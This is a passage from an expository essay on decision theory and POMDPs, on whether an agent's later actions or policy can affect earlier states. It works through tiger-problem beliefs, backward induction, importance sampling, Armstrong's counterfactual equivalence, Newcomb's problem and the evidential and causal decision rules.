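| Chance of missing the goal on the next move east | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Divide by the total, 0.550 | 0.182 | 0.082 | 0.736 |

The probability that the agent was in square 2 falls from 45% to 8%. If the agent had moved west instead and missed the goal, that probability would have risen to 74%. The later action therefore affects what the agent concludes about its earlier position, which can look like an influence on the past.

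We can check this by averaging over what the agent might see. A move east misses the goal with probability 0.55, in which case the probability that the agent was in square 2 is 8.2%. It reaches the goal with probability 0.45, in which case that probability is 90%. The average is 0.55 × 0.082 + 0.45 × 0.9, or 45%, the same as before. A move west also gives 45%. The agent's choice determines what it can find out about its earlier position, but does not alone make any earlier position more likely. If an action changed this average, the action form would be false.

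**Delayed effects.** A dose of fertiliser may damage a plant's roots three days later, but the cause still comes before the effect. As with old root damage, the remedy is to include whatever still matters in the state. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes this as extending the state to include the environment's memory.

**Delayed observations.** Suppose the neighbour posts a soil sample on the first day and gets a letter on the third day telling her that the soil was waterlogged. The letter is about the first day, but she observes it on the third. To model this, it is enough to keep the result in the state until the letter arrives. Watering the plant on the second day doesn't change what the sample contained.

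**Rewards for past events.** Hutter gives the example of a chess player that is rewarded only at the end of a game it wins. The reward may be due to a brilliant move an hour earlier, but it doesn't change that move. A later event can cancel an earlier reward, as when officials take back a swimmer's medal after a drug test. The modeller can enter the loss at the time the officials make their decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss that cancels a reward from two steps earlier has to be about 1.23 times as large as the reward, because discounting over those two steps multiplies the loss by 0.81.

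A player at step 50 may load a game saved at step 10. Loading affects the state at step 51 but does not change the state at step 10, because time steps in a POMDP count interactions, regardless of the clock inside the game. The state must include the saved position, since otherwise the result of loading would depend on something outside the state.

**Time-reversible physics.** Newton's laws also work backwards, so an exact description of the present is enough to calculate the past. For example, an agent can turn a 12-position dial forward by one or two places. The dial was at 3, the agent turned it by two, and it is now at 5. If we keep the present position at 5 but change the turn to one place, the dial must have started at 4. If we keep the starting position at 3 and change the turn to one place, the dial ends at 4. Only the second calculation describes an intervention, and it leaves the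 past unchanged. The laws of motion don't determine which position to hold fixed, but a POMDP does, because it begins with a distribution over starting states.

### Which cases break which form

Some of the cases that put pressure on the assumption break neither form, and only a loop in time clearly breaks both.

| Case | Action form | Policy form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden illness makes a certain action more likely | Holds | Holds | The action is evidence of the illness but does not cause it |
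| An agent's model predicts its own actions as well as its observations | Holds | Holds | The agent may mistake evidence for an effect, but events keep their order |
| A predictor reads the policy and arranges the world to suit | Holds | Fails | The world depends on entries that the agent has not used |
| A driver cannot tell two junctions apart | Holds | Holds | The driver has lost part of the history, but events keep their order |
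| A robot learns its own source code | Holds if somebody forces the action from outside | Fails on Taylor's account | A robot with a different policy would have found different code |
| A message arrives from the future | Fails | Fails | A later action changes an earlier observation |

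## What depends on the assumption

The proofs of five standard results about POMDPs each contain a step that fails if earlier events can depend on what the agent later does or would do. The first result needs only the action form of the assumption, and the other four also need the policy form.

### One distribution for each policy

A POMDP alone doesn't determine the probability of any history, because it doesn't specify how the agent chooses actions. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) explains that adding a policy makes the process purely random. The probability of a history is then the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that contain it, and the probabilities of all possible runs must add up to 1.

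We can check that the probabilities sum to 1 by taking the product for a run of two steps and summing from right to left. The product ends with T(s₁, a₁, s₂) × O(s₂, a₁, o₂). The last observation, o₂, appears only in the last factor, so summing over o₂ turns that factor into 1. Then s₂ appears only in T(s₁, a₁, s₂), which sums to 1 in the same way, and so on back to s₀. Each sum works because no earlier factor contains the variable being summed over, and this is where the proof uses the action form.

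Suppose a lamp lights on Monday exactly when somebody presses a button on Tuesday. The factor for Monday then contains Tuesday's action. If the person's policy is to press the button exactly when the lamp was on, the runs "on, pressed" and "off, not pressed" each get probability 1, for a total of 2. If the policy is to press exactly when the lamp was off, every run gets probability 0.

If two distributions over infinite runs give every finite beginning the same probability, they are the same distribution. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) uses a theorem of Carathéodory's to show this.

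The order of events can differ between runs. *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* (Mrani-Zentar, Simpson and Yüksel, 2022) studies teams in which chance and earlier actions determine who acts next. It cites a theorem by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen that every action is a well-defined random variable if each member's information depends only on chance and on the actions already taken.

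When the keeper reads the agent's policy before placing the tiger, the tiger's starting position depends on the policy, but each policy still has exactly one distribution over histories.

### Why the policy cancels

Two agents with the same history hold the same belief, even if they follow different policies. To see why, suppose an agent has the history h₂ = a₀o₁a₁o₂. Its belief in a state s₂ is the total probability of the runs that contain this history and end in s₂, divided by the total probability of all runs that contain it. Write W(s₂) for the part of the numerator that comes from the environment:

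W(s₂) = Σ b₀(s₀) T(s₀, a₀, s₁) O(s₁, a₀, o₁) T(s₁, a₁, s₂) O(s₂, a₁, o₂), summed over s₀ and s₁.

The policy's factors contain no states. They are therefore the same in every term, and we can take them outside the sums:

b(s₂) = π(a₀ | h₀) π(a₁ | h₁) W(s₂) / [π(a₀ | h₀) π(a₁ | h₁) Σₛ W(s)] = W(s₂) / Σₛ W(s)

For example, one agent in the tiger problem always listens. Another tosses a coin before each step and listens on heads and opens the left-hand door on tails. Both happen to listen twice and hear two growls from the left.

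| | Always listens | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the policy's factors | 1 | 0.25 |
| Probability of this history with the tiger on the left | 0.3613 | 0.0903 |
| Probability of this history with the tiger on the right | 0.0113 | 0.0028 |
| Belief that the tiger is on the left | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The second agent was less likely to end up with this history, but by the same factor wherever the tiger was.

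For this reason, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) call the belief state "strategy independent" in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. *Introduction*, an online textbook chapter on POMDPs, calls the result "extremely important".

The factors cancel only if the action is independent of the present state given the history. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) notes that this is always true in the standard setting. If the tiger's smell affected how the coin landed, an observer who knew only the growls and the actions could not cancel the factors.

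The other requirement, that W contain no policy, is the policy form. Suppose two agents know how the keeper places the tiger, but only one has the unused entry that makes the keeper put it on the left instead of tossing a coin. Both listen and hear a growl from the right. The agent with the entry is still certain that the tiger is on the left, but the other gives that a probability of 0.15.

### Solving the last choice first

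Backward induction starts with the last step and finds the best action for every history the agent might have by then. It then moves to the step before, taking the last choices as settled, and continues back to the start. Ignoring discounting, a policy's expected total reward is

(expected reward before the last step) + Σₕ P(h) Σₛ b_h(s) R(s, π(h)),

where h runs over the histories possible at the last step, b_h is the belief after h, and π(h) is the action the policy gives for h.

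Only π(h) depends on the entries for the last step. The probability of reaching h depends on earlier entries, the belief b_h doesn't depend on the policy, and the agent has already received the rewards from before the last step. We can therefore maximise the whole sum by picking the best action for each history separately. *Introduction* extends this to every earlier step by induction and shows that no policy can do better, from any history, than the value found by working backwards.

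The neighbour could write about 4.4 trillion different sheets, but if she works backwards, she needs to compare only two actions for each of the 42 entries, or 84 values in all. If an entry for the third morning could change where the plant stood on the first, it would also change P(h) and b_h for other histories, so she could no longer choose the entries separately. The recursive equation for Vₜ, known as the Bellman equation, can fail for the same reason in environments that respond to the policy.

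Since the method picks one best action for each history, an agent never needs to choose at random. Sinha and Mahajan point out that this conclusion relies on perfect memory.

The agent can also work backwards using summaries of its history other than its belief. Sinha and Mahajan require that a summary be enough to predict the next reward and the summary's next value. For a machine whose condition is visible only on inspection, the condition after the last inspection and the time since then are enough. *Introduction* explicitly adds that these predictions must not depend on the policy.

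When choices have no fixed order, it is harder to say which one is last. For this reason, Mrani-Zentar and colleagues consider backward induction particularly difficult to apply to their teams, although each run has its own order.

### Why the best plan stays best

If the neighbour has written the best possible sheet, she has no reason to tear it up when she sees the leaves on the second morning. If some other continuation were better after the history h, she could have written it into the sheet under h, and this would have raised the sheet's expected total by P(h) × γᵗ × (the gain after h), where t is the number of steps before h. The original sheet would then not have been the best.

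This argument works only if h has a positive probability, because a bad entry for an impossible history doesn't lower the expected reward. It also assumes that changing the entries from h onwards doesn't change anything else, including the probability of h and the rewards after other histories. That assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent's prize after one result of a coin toss depends on what it would pay after the other.

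The neighbour must also remember enough to know that she is at h, and she must still value the outcomes as she did when she wrote the sheet. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the term *time inconsistency* for when an agent plans an action, events unfold as the plan allowed for, and the agent then does something else. An agent that always counts only the next ten steps is prone to this because its horizon moves forward with each step, and a fixed last step avoids the problem.

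Discounting can cause the same problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls a discount function *temporally consistent* if delaying two streams of rewards by the same amount never reverses the preference between them. Suppose an agent divides a reward t days away by 1 + t. It prefers 15 points in six days (worth 2.14) to 10 points in four days (worth 2). Four days later, it prefers the 10 points (now worth 10) to the 15 (now worth 5). Geometric discounting instead multiplies a reward by a constant γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 per day, the larger reward is worth 1.215 times as much as the smaller one on both occasions. Strotz proved in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind when the discount depends solely on the delay. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends his result to discount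 functions that change over time.

Unstable preferences can make an agent abandon its plan even when no later action affects an earlier state, so a change of mind alone is not evidence that the assumption has failed.

### Judging one policy by another's experience

Suppose we have records of an agent that followed policy π, and we want to know how well another policy, π′, would have done. The ratio of a run's probabilities under the two policies is

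P(run | π′) / P(run | π) = [π′(a₀ | h₀) / π(a₀ | h₀)] × [π′(a₁ | h₁) / π(a₁ | h₁)] × …

The factors b₀, T and O cancel because they are the same for both policies. We can therefore estimate the value of π′ without knowing the environment's rules, by multiplying each recorded total reward by this ratio and averaging the results. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*.

In the tiger problem, suppose the recorded agent listened once and then tossed a coin to decide whether to open the right-hand door or listen again. The new policy is to open the right-hand door after a growl from the left and to listen again after a growl from the right. In 1,000 runs we can expect about these numbers:

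| Growl and second action | Runs | Average total reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, opened the right-hand door | 250 | −7.5 | 2 |
| Left, listened | 250 | −2 | 0 |
| Right, opened the right-hand door | 250 | −84.5 | 0 |
| Right, listened | 250 | −2 | 2 |

The weighted average is (250 × 2 × −7.5 + 250 × 2 × −2)/1,000, or −4.75, which equals the new policy's expected reward. The method works only if the recorded agent sometimes took each action the new policy would take.

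It also needs the policy form of the assumption. If the keeper had placed the tiger after reading the recorded agent's policy, he might have placed it differently for the new one. Then the b₀ factors would not cancel, and adding more records would not correct the estimate.

### Three environments that look alike

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) compares POMDPs that have the same actions and observations but possibly different hidden states. It treats the reward as part of the observation. Two such POMDPs are *equivalent* if, for every policy and every history so far, each possible later history has the same probability in both, so an agent inside one of them can never find out which it is in.

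His example has a single turn and two actions, which we can call red and blue. Red leads to either red-0 or red-1, and blue leads to either blue-0 or blue-1.

- **Environment A** has one starting state. Whichever action the agent takes, chance then picks between its two outcomes with equal probability.
- **Environment B** has two equally likely starting states that look the same. The starting state determines the outcome of red, but chance still picks the outcome of blue after the agent acts.
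- **Environment C** also has two equally likely starting states that look the same, but here the starting state determines both outcomes. One start gives red-0 or blue-0, the other red-1 or blue-1.

An agent gets to act once, and in all three environments it sees each outcome of its chosen action half the time. The environments are therefore equivalent. They differ in how the outcome of one action relates to what the other action would have produced:

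| What red would give, what blue would give | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-0, blue-0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| red-0, blue-1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| red-1, blue-0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| red-1, blue-1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To make this difference precise, Armstrong imagines several agents that share the same luck. He defines an *environment policy* as a list of chance outcomes fixed in advance: the starting state, the next state for every combination of state, action and turn, and the observation for every state and turn. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its entries. If two agents with the same environment policy take the same action in the same state on the same turn, they move to the same next state.

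Two POMDPs are *counterfactually equivalent* if, for any group of agents with policies π₁, π₂ and so on, the probability that they see the histories H₁, H₂ and so on is the same in both. That probability is

Σₑ P(e) × P(H₁ | e, π₁) × P(H₂ | e, π₂) × …, summed over all environment policies e.

With only one agent, counterfactual equivalence reduces to ordinary equivalence. With two agents, if one takes red and the other takes blue, the probability that the first sees red-0 and the second sees blue-1 is 1/4 in A and B but zero in C. So A and B are counterfactually equivalent to each other but not to C.

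### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose an agent took blue and saw blue-1. Would red have given red-0? One way to define this *counterfactual probability* is to use the actual history h to work out how likely each hidden state was at the moment t when the agent chose, and then to run the model forwards from there with the other action:

P(h′ would have happened | h) = Σₛ P(sₜ = s | h) × P(h′ | hₜ, sₜ = s),

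where h′ is the alternative history and hₜ is the part that it shares with h. In A there is only one starting state, so the answer is 1/2. In C, seeing blue-1 reveals the starting state, and the answer is 0.

This definition is awkward when we ask what would have happened if the agent had taken the action it did take. Suppose it took red and saw red-0. In A, the formula gives red-0 a probability of only 1/2, because it samples the outcome again, whereas in B it gives 1. With an environment policy, the probability is 1 in both, since the list already contains the outcome.

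No experiment on single runs can tell A from C. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) makes the same general point about transition rules, that many mechanisms produce the same probabilities for every action but differ in what would have happened otherwise. In a further environment that pairs red-0 with blue-1 and red-1 with blue-0, the answer to the question about red-0 is 1. The observable probabilities are therefore compatible with answers of 0, 1/2 and 1.

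Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, respond by calculating the highest and lowest answers that any compatible mechanism allows. Their examples include whether a different dose would have saved a patient with sepsis. To keep the range from spanning all of 0 to 1, they add assumptions, such as that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. Their mechanisms resemble Armstrong's environment policies, but a mechanism's entries need not be independent. Armstrong's rule of multiplying the entries' probabilities is thus a convention for reading a transition rule, and an agent could not test it.

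### Moving all chance to the start

Armstrong's main theorem is that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns m, there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which only the initial state is random. The proof builds one:

- A state of the new POMDP consists of a state of the old one, an environment policy and a turn counter.
- At the start, chance picks an environment policy with its usual probability. The old state is the starting state on that list, and the counter is at 0.
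- After each action, the new POMDP looks up the next state and observation on the list and adds 1 to the counter. The list itself never changes.

With the same environment policy, an agent sees the same things in the new POMDP as in the old one, and each list has the same probability in both. In the tiger problem, the new initial state would determine where the tiger is, whether each growl will be correct, and where the tiger goes if the agent opens a door.

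For environment A, the construction produces 488,281,250 states, although eight are enough: four equally likely starting states (one for each row of the table) and the four outcomes. The number of states also grows with m, so the construction would need infinitely many if the number of turns were unlimited.

Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, describe a similar construction for comparing policies. They attach a list of random numbers to the initial state and use up one number at each step to determine the next state. Every policy can then be tested on the same lists, so none looks better merely because its random numbers were more favorable. But their method preserves only ordinary equivalence. If a number below 0.5 gives red-0 for one action and blue-0 for the other, the construction turns environment A into environment C. Armstrong avoids this by giving each combination of state, action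 and turn its own entry.

### Learning about the initial state

When all the randomness is in the initial state, an agent that knows the rules can learn only about that state. Armstrong defines a *pure learning process* as a weighted sum of the agent's probabilities for the possible initial states, with fixed weights between 0 and 1. For example, if the initial states in which red would give red-0 have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the sum is the probability that red would give red-0.

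In environment A this probability starts at 1/2. If the agent takes red, it becomes 1 half the time and 0 the other half. If the agent takes blue, it stays at 1/2. The average is 1/2 either way, so the agent can decide whether to find out but can't make one answer more likely than the other.

Armstrong proves that every deterministic POMDP that is counterfactually equivalent to the original gives the same pure learning processes, so it does not matter which one is used. He groups the initial states that lead to the same histories under every deterministic policy, and shows that matching groups must have the same total probability in each model. For example, the eight-state version of A and the version with 488 million states both have four groups with positive probability, each with probability 1/4.

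*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* applies related ideas to agents that learn what their goal is while they pursue it. If such an agent can influence what it learns, it may sacrifice reward under every possible goal to steer its learning.

That an agent can learn about the initial state without influencing it depends on a step that Armstrong takes before he states any theorem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an initial state s after history h under policy π is

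P(s₀ = s | h, π) = P(h | s₀ = s, π) × P(s₀ = s | π) / Σᵣ P(h | s₀ = r, π) × P(s₀ = r | π),

where r runs over all the initial states. Armstrong replaces P(s₀ = s | π) with P(s₀ = s), because the initial state is "obviously independent" of the policy. He later says the same of environment policies.

That replacement is the policy form of the assumption. In a deterministic POMDP, the initial state and the policy entries used so far determine everything that has happened, so the assumption holds in full if the initial state is independent of the policy. In the keeper's environment, the initial state depends on the policy. The tiger starts on the left with probability 1 under one policy and 1/2 under another, so an agent that chooses between those policies changes the probability of the fact it is trying to learn.

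## Actions as evidence about earlier states

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent learns nothing new about the hidden state from its own choice. But if the state influences the choice other than through the history, the choice becomes evidence about the state without changing it, and both forms of the assumption can still hold. Decision theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence when deciding what to do, mostly in debates over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

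### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chose, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

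Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that 1,000 agents face the problem, half of whom it expects to one-box.

| | Takes the opaque box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full (500 agents) | 495 agents get $1,000,000 | 5 agents get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty (500 agents) | 5 agents get nothing | 495 agents get $1,000 |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An evidential decision theorist conditions on the action, which means comparing the two averages in the last row:

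- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

A causal decision theorist intervenes on the action, as when somebody turns the barometer's needle by hand. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the probability that it is full, q, is the same for both actions:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × q
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

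Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. At q = 0.5, the values are $500,000 and $501,000.

The two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability p, an evidential agent one-boxes when 1,000,000 × p > 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p), or p > 0.5005. In general, the threshold is one half plus the smaller prize divided by twice the larger one. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold would be 55%. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that situations with this structure are fairly common. Their examples include employers who predict whether an employee is trustworthy and parents who predict what their children intend. Such guesses are seldom perfect but often much better than chance.

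One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers can answer that the predictor offered one-boxers more, and that each of the 495 millionaires would have received another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Both claims are true, but the first compares agents whose boxes had different contents, while the second compares two actions by one agent facing the same boxes.

Philosophers remain divided. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.0% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31.2% towards one-boxing. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. Two-boxing also led in the 2009 survey, by 31.4% to 21.3%, but PhilPapers warns against comparing the two results because the surveys had different populations and methods.

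### The kitten and the parasite

The toxoplasmosis problem has the same structure, but here most people's intuition favours the causal answer. A parasite makes its hosts sick and also attracts them to cats. The agent can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and harmless, but infected people are more likely to do so. In an older version, the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Everitt and colleagues find that version confusing because everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer.

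In one example, half of all agents are infected. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 point to an agent's score, and being sick subtracts 10.

| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the action | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
| Intervening on the action | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

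An evidential agent therefore doesn't pet the kitten, even though avoiding it doesn't improve the agent's health, while a causal agent pets the kitten and gains a point.

Evidential decision theorists can reply with the tickle defence. Suppose the parasite works only by producing an urge to pet kittens, and the agent can feel the urge. An agent that feels it already assigns an 80% probability to being infected. If healthy and infected agents are equally likely to resist the urge, resisting it is no evidence of health. Petting is then worth −7 and leaving the kitten alone −8, so the evidential agent pets it too. In POMDP terms, the urge is now part of the history, and given that history the action no longer depends on the state. The reply fails if the parasite also affects behaviour in ways the agent can't notice. One-boxers may also be reluctant to accept it, because it implies that an evidential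 agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relied only on an inclination the agent can feel.

Everitt and colleagues propose to judge decision theories by which gets the most utility. On that basis they count one-boxing and petting as the correct choices and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer. But they seem to measure utility in two ways. On average, one-boxers are richer than two-boxers, and agents who leave the kitten alone are better off than those who pet it. Petting does better only if we hold the infection fixed, and two-boxing also does better if we hold the contents of the box fixed. Treating the two cases differently requires a further reason, for example that the predictor reads the agent's policy and the parasite does not, in which case the policy form of the assumption fails for the predictor.

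### Planning over several steps

Both puzzles involve a single choice. To extend the two theories to longer problems, Everitt and colleagues use a causal graph in which a hidden state s influences every action and every observation (which here includes the reward). Each action and observation also influences everything after it. The probability of the state together with a history is

P(s) × P(a₀ | s) × P(o₁ | s, a₀) × P(a₁ | s, a₀o₁) × P(o₂ | s, a₀o₁a₁) × …

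Events occur in the same order as in a POMDP, but the factors for actions contain s, so they no longer cancel when the agent updates its belief. Any agent that uses this model, causal or evidential, treats its *past* actions as evidence about the state. The model must also give every action positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an event with probability zero.

What separates the theories is how they treat actions that the agent has yet to take. After history h, the agent considers action a and needs a probability for the next observation o:

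- **Causal rule:** Σₛ P(s | h) × P(o | s, h, a). The agent does not use a as evidence about s.
- **Next-action rule:** Σₛ P(s | h, a) × P(o | s, h, a). The agent uses a as evidence about s.
- **Whole-policy rule:** P(o | h, a, and every later action follows π). The agent also uses what it is going to do later.

Under each rule, the agent works backwards from the last step and picks the best action at every history.

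The causal rule has no separate whole-policy version because it would give the same answers. Suppose the agent intervenes on all its future actions at once. To get the probability of the next observation, we sum over all later observations. Each sum equals 1, as in the proof that a POMDP's probabilities add up to 1, so the future actions drop out of the formula. Everitt and colleagues' theorem therefore follows from the action form of the assumption.

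The causal rule does respond to the order of events. Suppose that, before the predictor makes its guess, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The fine is larger than the $1,000 that two-boxing gains, so an agent that has signed will one-box. The predictor foresees this and fills the box. A causal agent values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000, so it signs. An evidential agent expects $990,000 without the contract, so it refuses. If the predictor has already guessed, a causal agent has no reason to sign either.

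The two evidential rules can assign very different values to the same policy. In another variation, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses, and the choice to look is not itself evidence about the contents.

| Policy | Next-action rule | Whole-policy rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
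| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An agent using the next-action rule expects to find a full box half the time if it looks, because it has not yet one-boxed. An agent using the whole-policy rule expects a full box 99% of the time, because it counts its future one-boxing as evidence. Both refuse to look, because once they had seen the contents, taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more and would no longer be evidence of anything, so they would two-box. A next-action agent would pay up to $489,000 not to see inside the box, whereas in an ordinary POMDP, free information never lowers the value of the best plan.

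The two rules lead to different actions in a small invented example. An agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. In the morning it can buy a cure for 6 points, and infected and healthy agents are equally likely to do so. At noon it loses 10 points if it is infected and untreated. In the evening it meets a kitten, and in the model, as before, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet it.

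By the evening the agent knows whether it fell ill, so petting the kitten just gains a point, and the agent will do it under any of the rules. In the morning, the next-action agent puts its chance of infection at 0.5. Going without the cure is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 1 = −4 and buying it is worth −6 + 1 = −5, so the agent doesn't buy it. The whole-policy agent takes into account that it will pet the kitten that evening, and so raises its estimate of the chance of infection to 0.8. Going without the cure is now worth −7, so the agent buys the cure. This seems a poor reason to buy it, because if every agent that follows the rule will pet the kitten, healthy or not, then petting is no evidence about such an agent's health, whatever the model implies about people in general.

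Everitt and colleagues' example also involves a doctor, but with the preferences reversed. Seeing the doctor loses the agent 4 points, while an agent that stays away may fall ill before it meets any kitten. Staying away is worth about −4.3 under the next-action rule and −3.5 under the whole-policy rule, so only the whole-policy agent stays away. They explain that this agent plans not to pet a kitten if it meets one, and that this plan is a sign of health. However, the result depends on how the model treats agents that fall ill. These agents still make a second choice, which has no effect, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. This halves the weight of the illness cases when the agent conditions on its policy. Without this second choice for ill agents, staying away would be worth about −5.1 and both agents would see the doctor.

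The whole-policy rule conditions on the agent's actions agreeing with the policy in the history that occurs, not on all the actions the policy specifies. An agent could therefore seem to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. Everitt and colleagues answer that the agent would usually reject such a plan, because it must pick the best action at every history, and the improbable action would seldom be the best one once it was raining.

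One difficulty with the causal rule is that its advice depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Newcomb's problem can be modelled without a hidden state, by specifying only that a million turns up 99% of the time after one-boxing and 1% of the time after two-boxing. An agent could not tell this model from the original by experience. But nothing in it is settled before the choice, so a causal agent one-boxes instead of two-boxing. The evidential rules give the same advice in both models. As with Armstrong's three environments, the observable probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a causal agent needs to know. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how a modeller should in general divide uncertainty between the hidden state and later chance.

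### Must a rational agent hold the past fixed?

Savage's theory avoids the dispute by requiring states to be independent of acts. Comparing actions state by state is safe only if the action doesn't affect which state comes about. Suppose the neighbour divides the possibilities into "the plant is alive on Sunday" and "the plant is dead on Sunday". In either state she is better off without the trouble of having watered it, so the comparison implies that she should never water it. This is wrong because watering affects whether the plant survives.

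But "independent" could mean that the action has no effect on the state or that it provides no evidence about it. The two readings agree in the plant example but not in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues note that Savage's theory needs a probability for each outcome given each action. We could supply it by conditioning or by intervening, and the theory does not specify which to use.

Causal decision theorists choose the causal reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they take the way an outcome's probability depends on an option to be causal rather than merely evidential. David Lewis gave an influential version in *Causal decision theory* (1981). A *dependency hypothesis* is a complete account of how everything the agent cares about depends causally on what it does now. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but nothing it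 does now can affect that. It should therefore weigh the hypotheses by their present probabilities:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × V(A, K),

where K runs over the dependency hypotheses and V(A, K) is the value of action A if K is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one for a full box and one for an empty box, and two-boxing is better under both. An agent that plans in a POMDP does much the same with its belief, which it doesn't revise in light of the action it is considering.

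Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, attacks this treatment of the past in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. He assumes that the past and the laws of nature together determine what everyone does, and that people nevertheless make free choices. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2 now. Alice must take one of two bets:

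| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past caused Alice to take Bet 2. She can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and that the theory "stands refuted".

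This is harder for a two-boxer to accept than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that one-boxing would have left her with nothing. Alice can say that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, but only by imagining that she took Bet 2 even though the past had determined that she would not. That outcome is impossible, as is one other of the four in the table.

A causal decision theorist might therefore leave those cells out and evaluate each bet only in the cases where Alice could take it, which makes Bet 2 the better choice. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, a wrong prediction is unlikely but possible, so all four cells stay and the theorist still recommends taking both boxes. The drawback of this approach is that the recommendation would switch abruptly from two boxes to one if the predictor's accuracy rose from 99.999% to a guaranteed 100%.

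Holding the past fixed is also a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. As the blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains, an agent has no causal control over the distant past or the laws, so it seems that it should hold both fixed. But deterministic laws and the distant past together entail what the agent will do, so its action cannot vary. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, makes the same point with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened. On the standard account, if a present choice had been different in a deterministic world, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different.

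Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* turns this into a dilemma. Suppose an agent cares only about speaking the truth and is confident of some deterministic theory. Someone asks her whether the theory is true. Surely she should say "yes". But suppose she is 95% confident, thinks herself equally likely to give either answer if the theory is true, and holds the past fixed while letting the laws give way:

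| Case | Probability | "Yes" would be | "No" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and she is going to say "yes" | 0.475 | True | True |
| The theory is true and she is going to say "no" | 0.475 | False | False |
| The theory is false | 0.05 | False | True |

In the top row, "no" would be true because answering "no" would have required a break in the laws, which would have made the theory false. "No" therefore has a 52.5% chance of being true, and "yes" has a 47.5% chance.

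If she holds the laws fixed instead, "yes" has a 95% chance of being true, as it should, but a different choice would have meant a different past. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the contents of the box depend on what the past and the laws determine her to do, the box would then have been full if she had one-boxed. So she should take one box, which a causal decision theorist does not want to say. Elga argues that causal decision theorists are under pressure both to answer "yes" about the theory and to take two boxes whenever two-boxing causally dominates, but can't do both.

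This dilemma doesn't arise in a POMDP, because its laws don't cover the agent. We can vary the action while holding the starting state and the transition rule fixed, without contradiction. The problem returns if the state includes the agent, just as it arose when the neighbour's sheet became part of the state.

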